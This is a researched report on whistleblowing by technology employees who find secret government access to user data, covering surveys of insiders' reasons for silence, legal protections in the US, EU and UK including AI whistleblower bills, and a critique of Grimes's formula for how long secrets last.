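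Oelrich's *Intention without action* (2021) compared actual and hypothetical whistleblowing in a survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Almost a fifth had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their company, and Oelrich asked them whether they had reported it. He gave the rest an imaginary case. Fear of retaliation discouraged reporting in both groups, but the estimated effect was four times as large for real cases, where each extra point of fear on a five-point scale went with a drop of about eight percentage points in reporting. When he compared only the firmest answers, the difference between real and imaginary cases was no longer statistically significant, so its size is uncertain. Rank, length of service, age and sex made no measurable difference to who reported a real case.

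Knowing that others know also makes people less likely to speak. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, had volunteers play a game in which one player offers to share a pot of money and the others can reject the offer. Only the player making the offer and one or two insiders know the size of the pot. When the pot is large, an insider who pays to reveal its size helps only the uninformed players. Close to 60% of insiders did so when nobody else could, but the share fell to 20% when a second insider could also speak. If two such insiders decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, so the uninformed players would be better off with a single insider. The drop in reporting disappeared when the pot was small and insiders gained by revealing its size.

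Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) reports that the more widely employees thought a problem was known, the less willing each was to raise it with top management. Researchers surveyed 132 employees of a large electronics company and their managers, then ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. The result held even after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would help.

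Mark Klein fits this pattern, since he came forward only after he stopped expecting others to tell the rest of the story. Under compartmentalisation, people often have no idea how many others know. Their behaviour is harder to predict, and neither experiment covers their situation.

Senior people may be no more willing to speak than their staff. In the *Global Integrity Report*, a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY, 43% of board members said they had kept quiet about a misconduct concern in the previous two years, against 19% of employees. Board members probably see more misconduct, which may explain part of the gap. But executives are often the ones who approve secret access, as at Yahoo and RSA.

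### Six conditions for speaking

*What Makes You a Whistleblower*, a field study in several countries, divides the decision into phases: an employee concludes that something is wrong, judges how serious it is, and then chooses whether and where to report it. The study does not cover what the employee needs in each phase, but the surveys do. Together they suggest six conditions. The insider has to understand what they are seeing, believe it is illegal or wrong, have proof, be able to bear the loss, have someone to tell, and expect that person to act.

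When the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board asked the federal employees what would affect their decision if they saw wrongdoing the next day, the most common worry, named by 74%, was whether they had enough evidence. John Tye, the lawyer who represented Twitter's Peiter Zatko, told Peterson that clients should photograph relevant documents with their own phones, but not break passwords or take more than they need. Collecting proof can also give a source away, which the two Meta researchers' lawyers say happened to their clients.

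Among the federal employees, 58% worried that what they saw might not count as wrongdoing, and the same share worried that it might not be serious enough. Employees who can see only one piece of a system have more reason for such doubts than someone who watches a colleague steal.

A third worried about not knowing whom to tell. They trusted journalists less than any federal watchdog to keep their names secret, and 80% said that being able to report anonymously mattered to them. In Oelrich's survey, employees reported more real cases at companies with more compliance measures, such as a compliance officer, training and a code of conduct.

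On the federal list, fear of being suspended, demoted or fired ranked lower, at 37%, than worry that nothing would be done, at 54%. The board concluded that agencies could encourage reports by acting on them. But respondents were answering about a hypothetical case, and if Oelrich is right, people underestimate their fear until they face a real one. Tye began his own advice by warning that "the safest thing is to go home and not be a whistleblower". He pointed out that some of the best-known sources of the previous decade were in their twenties or younger, with no mortgage or children, and could take risks that most people cannot.

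The table applies the conditions to the technology cases. Its last column covers insiders who kept quiet for good, or for a long time.

| Condition | Insiders who spoke | Insiders who kept quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Klein and Pasdar in part, Dragonfly's first source fully | Google's privacy reviewers fully, most Crypto AG engineers not |
| Proof | Documents from Klein, the Dragonfly source and Wynn-Williams, only an affidavit from Pasdar | Google's reviewers had written their own report |
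| Thinking it wrong | Klein, Pasdar, the Dragonfly source, Zatko and Wynn-Williams | Google's reviewers did, AT&T's Hemisphere staff perhaps not |
| Affording the loss | Klein had retired, Pasdar's contract had ended, Zatko had a settlement, the Dragonfly source was anonymous, Wynn-Williams risked heavy penalties | Klein until 2004, and Google staff under threat of dismissal |
| Someone to tell | EFF, the Government Accountability Project, reporters, Congress | Google's reviewers relied on executives, who met without them |
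| Expecting action | Pasdar probably, as Congress was debating immunity; unclear for most others | Unclear |

Klein's case is the most useful because he first stayed silent and later came forward. He held the same values and met the first three conditions two years before he acted. In the meantime he retired, and the *New York Times* report on warrantless wiretapping gave him an audience that already believed the government was spying. Google's privacy reviewers met the same three conditions but did not go public.

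Many people who stay silent therefore understand what is happening and disapprove of it, so the remaining conditions probably decide more cases. People sometimes come forward without meeting every condition, however. Pasdar spoke without documents, and Wynn-Williams spoke despite the penalties. Too few cases are known to say how much each condition matters, and the least is known about what insiders expected to happen.

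### What is different when the government benefits

An employee who finds fraud usually knows it is illegal, but one who finds government access may be told, often correctly, that it is lawful. Companies receive valid orders, their lawyers review them, and technicians carry out routine wiretaps every day. An employee who doubts this answer cannot easily check it, because the government may classify the order and the court's reasoning.

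Patriotism and fear for other people's safety can also keep employees silent. The federal employees' strongest reason to report wrongdoing was danger to people's lives, which 97% called important. But officials usually defend surveillance by saying it saves lives. An employee who believes them will think disclosure endangers lives, especially if the people under surveillance are strangers abroad and nobody can identify a victim.

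The usual places to report are also less useful. A third of federal witnesses told their immediate supervisor, but at a company that has agreed to help an intelligence agency, the supervisor may work for the person who approved it. Going to the authorities is no simpler when one of them receives the data. Tye found this as a State Department official who objected to the NSA's collection of Americans' communications under a presidential order. In an interview with Peterson, he said he hired two lawyers for $13,000 and took his complaint to the inspectors general of the State Department and the NSA, then to staff of the intelligence committees in Congress. The department and the NSA both reviewed his 2014 *Washington Post* article for classified material before it was published. He reached the public without breaking the law, but he was a lawyer with a security clearance who knew which offices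 to approach, and a network technician is unlikely to know that.

Employees who expose secret government access also stand to gain less money. The rewards that seem to have made healthcare employees much more likely to speak up come from what the government recovers from companies that cheated it. A company that secretly helps the government has usually not cheated it, so there is no recovery to share with the whistleblower.

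Most of these obstacles are smaller when the government with access is a foreign rival. An American engineer who objected to censoring searches for Beijing could expect sympathy in Washington and had a patriotic reason to speak. Along with the lower legal risk, this may help explain why insiders in the foreign cases more often spoke while they still had their jobs.

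## What legal risks and protections does an employee face?

Suppose an engineer at an American company is tracing a network fault and finds a feed of customers' messages going to a government agency. What she can safely do depends a great deal on whether she has already promised the government to keep such things secret, and also on whether the feed is legal and whom she tells.

### Insiders with and without a duty of silence

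If the engineer has a security clearance, she signed a nondisclosure agreement with the government to get it. That agreement normally lasts for life and entitles the government to any money she earns by breaking it. If she has no clearance but helps carry out a demand that comes with a gag order, her company will normally have told her about the order. Either way, a prosecutor could easily prove she knew the access was secret.

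An engineer who discovers a government data feed by accident, as Mark Klein did at AT&T, has not promised the government to keep it secret. The law that most directly covers leaks about electronic spying also punishes only people who knowingly reveal classified information, and nobody had told Klein that his discovery was classified.

Klein's protection depended on what he knew, because the criminal law makes no exception for people without clearances. In 2005 prosecutors charged two pro-Israel lobbyists, Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, with passing on defence information that officials had given them. The judge ruled that the Espionage Act could apply to private citizens but that prosecutors had to prove the men knew their disclosures were unlawful and could harm the country. The government dropped the case in 2009.

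The engineer could lose Klein's advantage just by asking what the feed is. If she asks her company's legal department, a lawyer may tell her that it is required by a classified order. If the company brings her in on a national security letter, its gag order will cover her too. She would then understand what she had found but be much less free to repeat it. Klein asked other technicians, who told him what they knew without binding him to secrecy.

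### Criminal charges

Leaks about electronic spying fall under section 798 of the federal criminal code, which covers classified information about communications intelligence and carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that the disclosure did harm. The section lets a person give the information to a congressional committee only if the committee has lawfully demanded it, so an employee who sends documents to a sympathetic senator may not be protected.

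Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917, before the modern classification system existed. Its main provisions cover information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is classified, and carry up to ten years in prison. Courts have not let defendants argue that the public needed to know. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced to five years and three months for sending one classified report to a news site.

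Prosecutors have used these laws mostly against government employees and contractors. They charged Edward Snowden under both. The Justice Department investigated Thomas Tamm, its former lawyer and the main source for the 2005 story on warrantless wiretapping, for years before closing the case without charges. Klein was never charged. An uncleared employee of a technology company therefore probably faces a lower risk of prison than a government analyst does, but there are too few cases to say how much lower.

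An employee who breaks the gag on a national security letter faces up to five years in prison if she knew of the gag and intended to obstruct an investigation. Someone who wants to expose a programme rather than warn a suspect may lack that intent. The government could still ask a court to enforce the gag, and disobeying the court's order would be contempt.

### Dismissal, lawsuits and lost shares

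Even if prosecutors take no interest, the employer may fire or sue the employee. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", which means the company can dismiss them for almost any reason that no statute forbids. They have usually also signed a confidentiality agreement. A court might refuse to enforce one against a genuine whistleblower, but Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that the threat of a lawsuit can keep someone quiet even if the company would lose the case.

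The company could also sue for theft of trade secrets. Trade-secret law protects commercially valuable information, which may not include a secret arrangement with an agency but might include the network diagrams that prove the arrangement exists. Criminal charges for trade-secret theft are unlikely, since prosecutors would have to show that the employee meant the information to benefit someone economically. Computer-crime law has also become less of a threat since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that people do not break the federal hacking statute by misusing files they are entitled to open. An engineer who opens off-limits files can still break it.

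Many employment contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. An arbitrator can act quickly and out of public view, as one did when Sarah Wynn-Williams published her book about Meta.

Technology workers also have an unusual amount of money at stake. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of a pending bill of that name, cites self-reported figures showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at the AI company Anthropic, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Employees earn their shares over several years and can sell them only at certain times, so someone who loses her job may lose several times her salary. American courts have not settled whether a whistleblower who wins her case can recover shares she had not yet earned. Gitau and colleagues add that many engineers are foreigners whose visas depend on their employer,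 so they may have to leave the country if they are dismissed.

### American protections and lawful access

The United States has no general whistleblower law for employees of private companies. Each statute protects reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing to particular people, and most are poorly suited to reports of undisclosed government access. They fit worst when the access is secret but legal, such as when the FISA court has approved it.

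| Protection | What the report must concern | Whom the employee can tell | Does it cover access that is lawful but secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whistleblower programme | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | Only if the company misled investors |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Fraud on shareholders and breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Only if the company misled investors |
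| Trade-secret immunity | A suspected violation of law | Officials and lawyers in confidence, or a court under seal | No |
| California Labor Code | A breach of any statute or regulation | Public agencies, supervisors, colleagues with power to investigate | Only while the employee reasonably believes the access is illegal |
| New York Labor Law | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies, supervisors | Only if it is dangerous |
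| Intelligence contractor protections | Breaches of federal law, gross waste, abuse of authority, danger to the public | Inspectors general, agency heads, intelligence committees | Possibly, as an abuse of authority |

None of these statutes protects a private employee who takes the story to a newspaper. Of those Klein approached, only his senator's office and perhaps EFF's lawyers would qualify as recipients under any of them.

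The SEC programme is the only one that pays well. A whistleblower whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives between 10 and 30% of the money collected. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has fined companies merely for having contract terms that could impede reporting. The rule also applies to privately held companies, including AI firms.

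The engineer could use the programme only if she could connect the feed to investors. She would have a plausible case if her company had told shareholders that it never gave governments bulk access to messages, and the feed showed this to be false. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has the same limit. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the act may protect staff at listed companies with AI products, but only if the disclosure concerns fraud or SEC rules. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the act also protects employees of a listed company's contractors, which could help a consultant in Babak Pasdar's position.

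Securities law exempts a company's secret work for an agency on a national security matter from the usual accounting rules if the agency's head directs the work in writing. The president has to authorise such directives, and in May 2006, during the AT&T lawsuit, President Bush gave that power to John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence. The exemption does not excuse lying to investors, but it could make legal a false accounting entry that an employee might otherwise report.

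The trade-secret immunity dates from 2016 and is useful because it covers documents. An employee can give a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if she does it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A private lawyer is therefore usually the safest first person to tell, even for an employee under a national security letter's gag order. But the immunity does not cover classified information as such, and a lawyer without a clearance is not entitled to receive it.

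California's general statute matters most in practice because so many technology companies are based there. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to think the access is illegal, even if she is wrong. Klein would have met that test easily, given Judge Walker's 2006 ruling against AT&T. The test is harder to meet once a company's lawyers have told an employee that a court approved the programme, even if she cannot see the order. If the company punishes her within 90 days of a protected report, California courts presume retaliation unless the company shows otherwise.

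Employees of intelligence contractors have only narrow channels for reporting wrongdoing. The federal law that protects most government contractors' employees excludes disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities. Congress filled part of the gap in January 2018, in the same act that renewed Section 702, by banning retaliation against intelligence contractors' employees who report through approved channels. Under a 1998 law, a contractor's employee can take an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. The employee can approach the committees directly only after notifying the agency and following its directions for contacting them securely.

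The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters" from urgent concerns. An engineer who accepts that a court approved scanning everyone's email but thinks the scanning is wrong probably has only a difference of opinion. It is also doubtful that her company counts as a contractor if it is obeying a directive rather than selling a service. Employees at AT&T, which sells call-record searches to the government, would have a stronger claim to coverage than employees at an email provider acting under compulsion.

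Even an employee with a good claim may not get a hearing. In 2005 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a race discrimination suit by Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, because trying it would have exposed state secrets. The state secrets privilege could also end a whistleblower's retaliation case if the jury had to learn the purpose of the government's access.

### The EU and Britain

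The European Union gives employees more freedom to go public. Its 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including the rules on privacy and data protection. They can report inside the company or directly to the authorities. If the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, employees can go to the press and remain protected. They can do so immediately if they have reason to think that an authority is involved in the breach, an exception that fits secret government access to company data.

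The directive would help most when the access is lawful in one country and unlawful in another. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because of surveillance under Section 702. An employee in Dublin who discovered that her company was sending Europeans' messages to an American agency might therefore be reporting a breach of EU law, even if the company were obeying a valid American order. But the directive does not affect national laws on classified information, and national security remains the responsibility of each member state. An employee who revealed that her company was secretly sending data to her own country's intelligence service might get no help from the directive.

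Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive and relies on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. This act also protects some disclosures to journalists, for instance when an employee reasonably expects her employer to destroy the evidence, but only if a tribunal finds that going to the press was reasonable. It does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, so anyone working for a telecommunications company who reveals an interception warrant without permission loses this protection and can go to prison for up to five years under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

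British law offers one route that American law lacks. An employee can give information to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who oversees surveillance, without breaching any duty of secrecy, if it is relevant to the commissioner's work. The commissioner can investigate and report to the prime minister, but the public may learn nothing. This route would do little for someone who objects to surveillance that Parliament has allowed.

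### Protections for employees of AI companies

Most recent proposals for whistleblower law in the United States concern AI companies, and they began with a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 journalists revealed that the company had been pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake.

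OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, which would have banned criticism on any subject, including dealings with governments. Dropping the ban helped potential whistleblowers of every kind, though employees still had their ordinary duties of confidentiality. The promise still governs the old agreements, but no statute backs it, and Bullock and Arnold note that the law did not stop other companies from proposing the same contract.

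In July 2024 insiders complained that other OpenAI agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. The company denied that it had ever barred such reports, and in October it published its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the policy for giving few details of how it would protect people. Reports also go through OpenAI's legal team, which would defend the company in any dispute. The legal team is an especially bad place to start for an employee who has found a secret government arrangement, because it is the department most likely to have approved the arrangement.

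In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary protections were insufficient because "they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Critics of lawful surveillance face the same gap in protection. The letter, which has no legal force, called on companies to allow anonymous reports to boards, regulators and outside experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. These requests covered only "risk-related" concerns, so they would apply to secret government access only if it created such a risk.

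California's SB 53, the first American state law with protections specifically for AI whistleblowers, took effect in January 2026. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed the group it protects and weakened its safeguards. The law covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who found a government data feed while fixing a network would not qualify. Covered employees are protected only when they report breaches of the law itself or dangers arising from a "catastrophic" risk. Sayidali and colleagues explain that this means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

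SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The law's safety protections therefore don't cover an AI company's secret but legal work for a federal agency, even if that work might contribute to a disaster. Any employee of the company could still report illegal access under California's older statute.

The EU opened a channel for confidential reports about breaches of its AI Act in November 2025. Under the act's timetable, people who make such reports have been protected by the EU's whistleblower directive since 2 August 2026. The act covers some government uses of AI. For instance, it bans building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, and it restricts how police may identify people by their faces in public. An employee who knew that her company was secretly helping police to break these rules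 could report it. But the act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, so she could not use it against those.

The broadest American proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), introduced by Senator Grassley with bipartisan support. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress. An employee who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it had not decided within 180 days, go to a jury. If she won, she would get her job back and double her lost pay. No contract could take these rights away, and the company could not force her into arbitration first. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, notes that the bill protects a much wider range of disclosures than SB 53.

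The bill would cover secret government access in some cases. An employee could report any breach of federal law connected with developing or using AI, which would include a chatbot company giving an agency its users' conversations without legal authority. If the access were legal, she would have to show that it posed a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and that the company had failed to respond appropriately. The bill does not mention privacy, and officials would argue that the access made the country safer. The phrase about failing to respond is new to federal whistleblower law, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete it because a company could cite almost any response as a defence.

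The bill would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI "by theft or other means". If a company secretly gave an agency a way to copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, an employee could argue that this made the weights easier for others to steal. The company would reply that it had created the access on purpose, and no court has yet had to decide whether a deliberate opening is a lapse.

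The bill protects only a "lawful act", which limits it most in cases of secret access. An engineer who found the feed by accident could tell any member of Congress about it. An engineer who was under a gag, or who knew that the information was classified, would first have to establish that telling a member was legal, and the bill gives her no new permission to disclose it. The bill would also have excluded many older forms of surveillance, because it does not cover ordinary commercial products with AI built into them. Yahoo's email scanner, which officials said the company had adapted from its spam filter, might not have qualified.

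As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending it to more of AI companies' contract workers. The U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the same month, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that whistleblower protection would be a worthwhile addition to an AI law, but did not include it in its minimum demands (ARI, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer bills to regulate advanced AI. None would override stronger state laws, so California's protections could survive them.

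Gitau and colleagues support the Grassley bill but also want it to protect employees who go public when official channels have failed or would be futile, much as the EU directive does. They would still exclude disclosures of classified information.

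## Does a large workforce make secret cooperation hard to hide?

A large technology company employs tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and at least one of them would probably expose secret cooperation with a government if much of the workforce knew about it. In most of the known cases very few employees knew, so the size of the workforce mattered much less.

### Why somebody might be expected to talk

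The philosopher Brian Keeley made a well-known version of the argument in 1999, when discussing the theory that federal agents had a part in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. He found it impossible to believe that no agent at the local office would have told a reporter, a lover or a relative. His reason, which Ross quotes in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, was that bureaucracies contain "too many people with too many different agendas to be easily controlled". Someone might speak out of guilt, leave evidence lying around, want a book deal or trade the secret for a lighter sentence. Keeley claimed only that anyone who thinks a large group has kept a secret needs a good reason, not that it could never happen.

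Technology may have made secrets harder to keep since then. Peter Swire, an American law professor, served on the panel that reviewed US surveillance for President Obama after Edward Snowden's disclosures. Swire (2015) argued in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that secrets that would once have lasted 25 or 50 years now come out much sooner. He explained why in a preview of the paper, which he wrote under the same title for the legal website Just Security.

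One of his reasons is that newspapers no longer control what gets published. The *New York Times* held its story on warrantless wiretapping from before the 2004 election until December 2005, but a source can now post the files online if a newspaper delays. Outsiders can also piece together small clues, as amateur astronomers do when they track spy satellites.

Swire also thought agencies now depend on people who dislike secrecy. Nobody he spoke to in the intelligence agencies called Snowden a whistleblower, while a leader at a major Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90% of its employees would.

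The agencies' methods have also changed. During the Cold War they could listen from outside the Soviet bloc or rely on a few telephone monopolies, such as AT&T, that had staff with security clearances. Their targets now use the same phones and email services as everyone else, so the public has a stake in what the agencies keep secret. The messages also pass through many newer companies that have no history of keeping such secrets. Some have many users but few employees, such as Instagram, which had 30 million users and 13 employees when Facebook bought it in 2012.

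In their talk *Delayed Disclosure*, the historians Aldrich and Moran attribute the decline of government secrecy mostly to technology, but also to a changed culture among intelligence contractors. Schneier on Security's *Government Secrecy and the Generation Gap* describes secrecy as an act of loyalty and explains that agencies used to build that loyalty by hiring people young and giving them jobs for life.

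Swire offered trends and examples but did not measure how long secrets last. His leading example was the 2015 theft of US government personnel records on 22 million people. Hackers stole those records, so the case is not evidence that insiders have become more likely to reveal secrets.

Known arrangements between companies and governments seem to have come out faster over time, but this does not show that secrets have become harder to keep. SHAMROCK stayed hidden for 30 years from 1945, AT&T's Hemisphere programme for about six from 2007, and Google's Dragonfly project for about 19 months. A recent secret can be on this list only if it came out quickly. An arrangement that began in 2015 and will come out in 2045 is missing today, so the delays would seem to shrink even if companies kept secrets as well as they ever had.

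### Grimes's formula

David Robert Grimes, a physicist who writes about pseudoscience, tried to calculate how long a secret of a given size would last. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. He treated leaks as rare events that happen independently of one another, like the clicks of a Geiger counter, and assumed that one leak is enough to expose the secret. The chance *L* that it has come out after *t* years is then

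L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

*N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is the yearly rate at which each of them leaks it. exp(x) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

The chance that one person keeps quiet for a year is 1 − p, so the chance that all *N* people do is (1 − p)^N. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one person talks that year. Grimes used the result as the yearly rate of leaks and multiplied it by the number of years. The rest of the formula turns the total into a probability.

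Nobody can observe *p* directly, so Grimes estimated it from three secrets that had come out. He assumed that each had a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was, and solved for *p*.

| Secret | People counted | Years hidden | Resulting *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's collection from internet companies | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
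| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

The PRISM figure means that about four in every million people who know such a secret would expose it each year. Grimes used it for his main calculations because the lowest estimate is the most favorable to the conspirators. Even with this figure, he calculated a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years if all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known that the Moon landings were fake.

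The same formula can be applied to a company that has been helping a government in secret for ten years.

| People in the know | Chance of exposure, lowest *p* | Chance of exposure, highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 96.5% | Over 99.9% |

A large workforce makes a secret harder to keep only if more people know it as a result. A company with 100,000 employees would almost certainly fail to hide something they all knew, but if only 50 of them know, the formula gives the same answer as it would for 50 people at a company with 500 employees.

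Grimes agreed that only people with adequate knowledge of a deception should count towards *N*. He thought secrets survive mostly through "keeping the number of agents low", and much less because the people involved are unusually discreet. His paper can therefore be read as an explanation of how to hide government access as much as an argument that it can't be hidden.

The absence of a leak is therefore weak evidence that no secret arrangement exists when few people would have known about it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has such an arrangement, and ten years pass without a leak. If the arrangement would have involved 100,000 people, the chance that it exists falls to about 3% even with the lowest *p*. If it would have involved 50 people, the chance falls only to 47% even with the highest *p*.

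### How many people knew about PRISM?

For PRISM, Grimes counted the entire staff of the NSA, 30,000 people. He knew that far fewer would have known about the programme, but he chose the high figure because spreading one leak over more people gives a lower *p*. Robbins (2017) objected in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that this includes everyone "from director down to janitor", and that the true number could have been hundreds or even tens.

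If 300 people knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives a *p* of about 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times higher. A secret known to fifty people would then have an 18% chance of exposure over ten years. The 0.2% in the table is misleadingly low because it combines a leak rate per employee with a count of people who know the secret. The assumption behind that rate is generous when applied to NASA, but it greatly understates the chance that insiders will expose a real secret.

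PRISM is also a poor guide to leak rates at technology companies because Snowden worked for an NSA contractor. No employee of the nine companies in the programme is known to have exposed it, but their leak rate need not have been tiny. Suppose 200 people across the nine companies understood the programme for an average of three and a half years before Snowden exposed it. If each had a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, more than 200 times Grimes's figure, there would still be about a 50% chance that none of them did.

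About 300 people at Google kept Dragonfly secret for about 19 months. Grimes's method turns that into a *p* of about 0.2%, at which 50 people would have a 60% chance of exposure over ten years. That *p* is probably too high for access that a company's own government has ordered, because Google's engineers risked their jobs, while people under a gag order can also go to prison. Dragonfly is also known only because somebody leaked it, which probably makes the estimate too high as well.

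The formula gives anything from 0.2% to 60% for the same 50 people and the same ten years, depending on which leak one uses to set *p*.

### Mistakes in the mathematics

The formula contains an error. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, which cannot be more than 1. It should be the average number of leaks per year, which can be higher. If a million people each have a leak rate of 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ per year, they will produce about four leaks a year on average, but the bracket gives 0.98.

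As a result, the formula gives any secret at least a 37% chance of surviving its first year, even if the whole world knows it. The correct yearly rate is about N × p, so the formula should be

L = 1 − exp(−tNp)

With a million people in the know, this gives the secret a 1.7% chance of surviving the year.

Kloptdatwel's *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on a Dutch sceptics' website, made this point in a note within days of the publication of Grimes's paper. His numbers are roughly right when *N* times *p* is small, as it is in the three cases he used to set *p*. For the huge groups in the conspiracy theories he examined, the formula makes secrets seem safer than they are. With the correct rate, a faked moon landing would reach a 95% chance of exposure in about 1.8 years, roughly half the time he gave.

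The error also makes the answer depend on the unit of time. In 2016 Grimes calculated that if health agencies and drug companies were hiding the dangers of vaccines, there would be a 95% chance of exposure after 3.15 years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the same bracket but counted in weeks, and a cover-up by drug companies alone now reached a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks. The group was about a fifth larger, which explains little of the change. Most of it came from the limit on the bracket, which rose from one leak a year to one a week.

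The error hardly matters for a small group. If 50 people know the secret, correcting the error changes the ten-year chance of exposure by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even at the highest *p*.

Grimes did publish a correction, but for a different mistake. He had wanted *N* to fall over time as conspirators died. His graph for 5,000 people showed the chance of exposure rising to 38% after 29 years and then falling. This is impossible, because the graph was supposed to show the chance that the secret had already come out, and nobody can make it secret again. Three days after publication a reader, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared the falling curves to dead patients coming back to life.

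The mistake was to multiply the latest yearly rate by the total number of years, as though the group had always been its final, smaller size. Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published that March, instead adds up the rate at each moment, so the curves only rise, but it leaves the bracket unchanged. Grimes wrote that his conclusions stood because he had assumed a constant number of conspirators, which is true for this particular mistake.

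Correcting the mathematics doesn't help with choosing *p*. In the discussion under the comment by nmrqip, Robbins pointed out that one of the three estimates was more than 50 times the others, and said nobody could extract a general value from so little data. Chris Bauch, who edited the paper for the journal, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defence of using the formula against the moon-landing theory, which fails for almost any plausible *p*, but it doesn't help much with a secret known to 50 people, where the result depends almost entirely on *p*.

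### Do secrets usually come out?

Even a larger set of cases would leave out the secrets that nobody has discovered. The philosopher David Coady used this gap to challenge the general claim that conspiracies tend to fail. He argued that nobody can say what share of secrets come out, because nobody can count the ones that have not, and that a conspiracy can succeed without staying secret forever. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, defends both points and uses them against Grimes.

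Grimes accepted that using exposed secrets might make his *p* too high, but thought his other assumptions more than made up for it. For example, counting 30,000 people instead of 300 makes *p* 100 times lower, which would offset quite a large bias. He also believed that even small conspiracies, such as Watergate, tend to come out quickly. But Watergate is an exposed secret, so we can't infer from it how many similar ones stayed hidden.

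Ross takes the objection further. Secrets that stay hidden may differ from exposed ones because the people running them choose their colleagues more carefully or threaten them more harshly. A larger sample of exposed secrets would not fix this, and Ross concludes that there is no feasible way to estimate *p*. That may be slightly too pessimistic. US agencies are supposed to declassify most documents after 25 years, and old files can reveal programmes that ended without anyone leaking them. Historians could use these files to see how often secrets of a given size survive. But agencies can keep some files closed for longer, and cooperation with companies is probably among the things they most want to protect.

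Coady's point about temporary secrecy matters especially for surveillance, because the government gets the data as soon as the access begins. SHAMROCK gave the NSA and its predecessors 30 years of telegrams before the Senate exposed it. When the press reported Yahoo's email scanner, officials said the scanning had already stopped. Ross replies to neither case, but his distinction between old and new conspiracies applies to both. Even if a large secret comes out eventually, that is no reason to expect it to come out in its first year or two.

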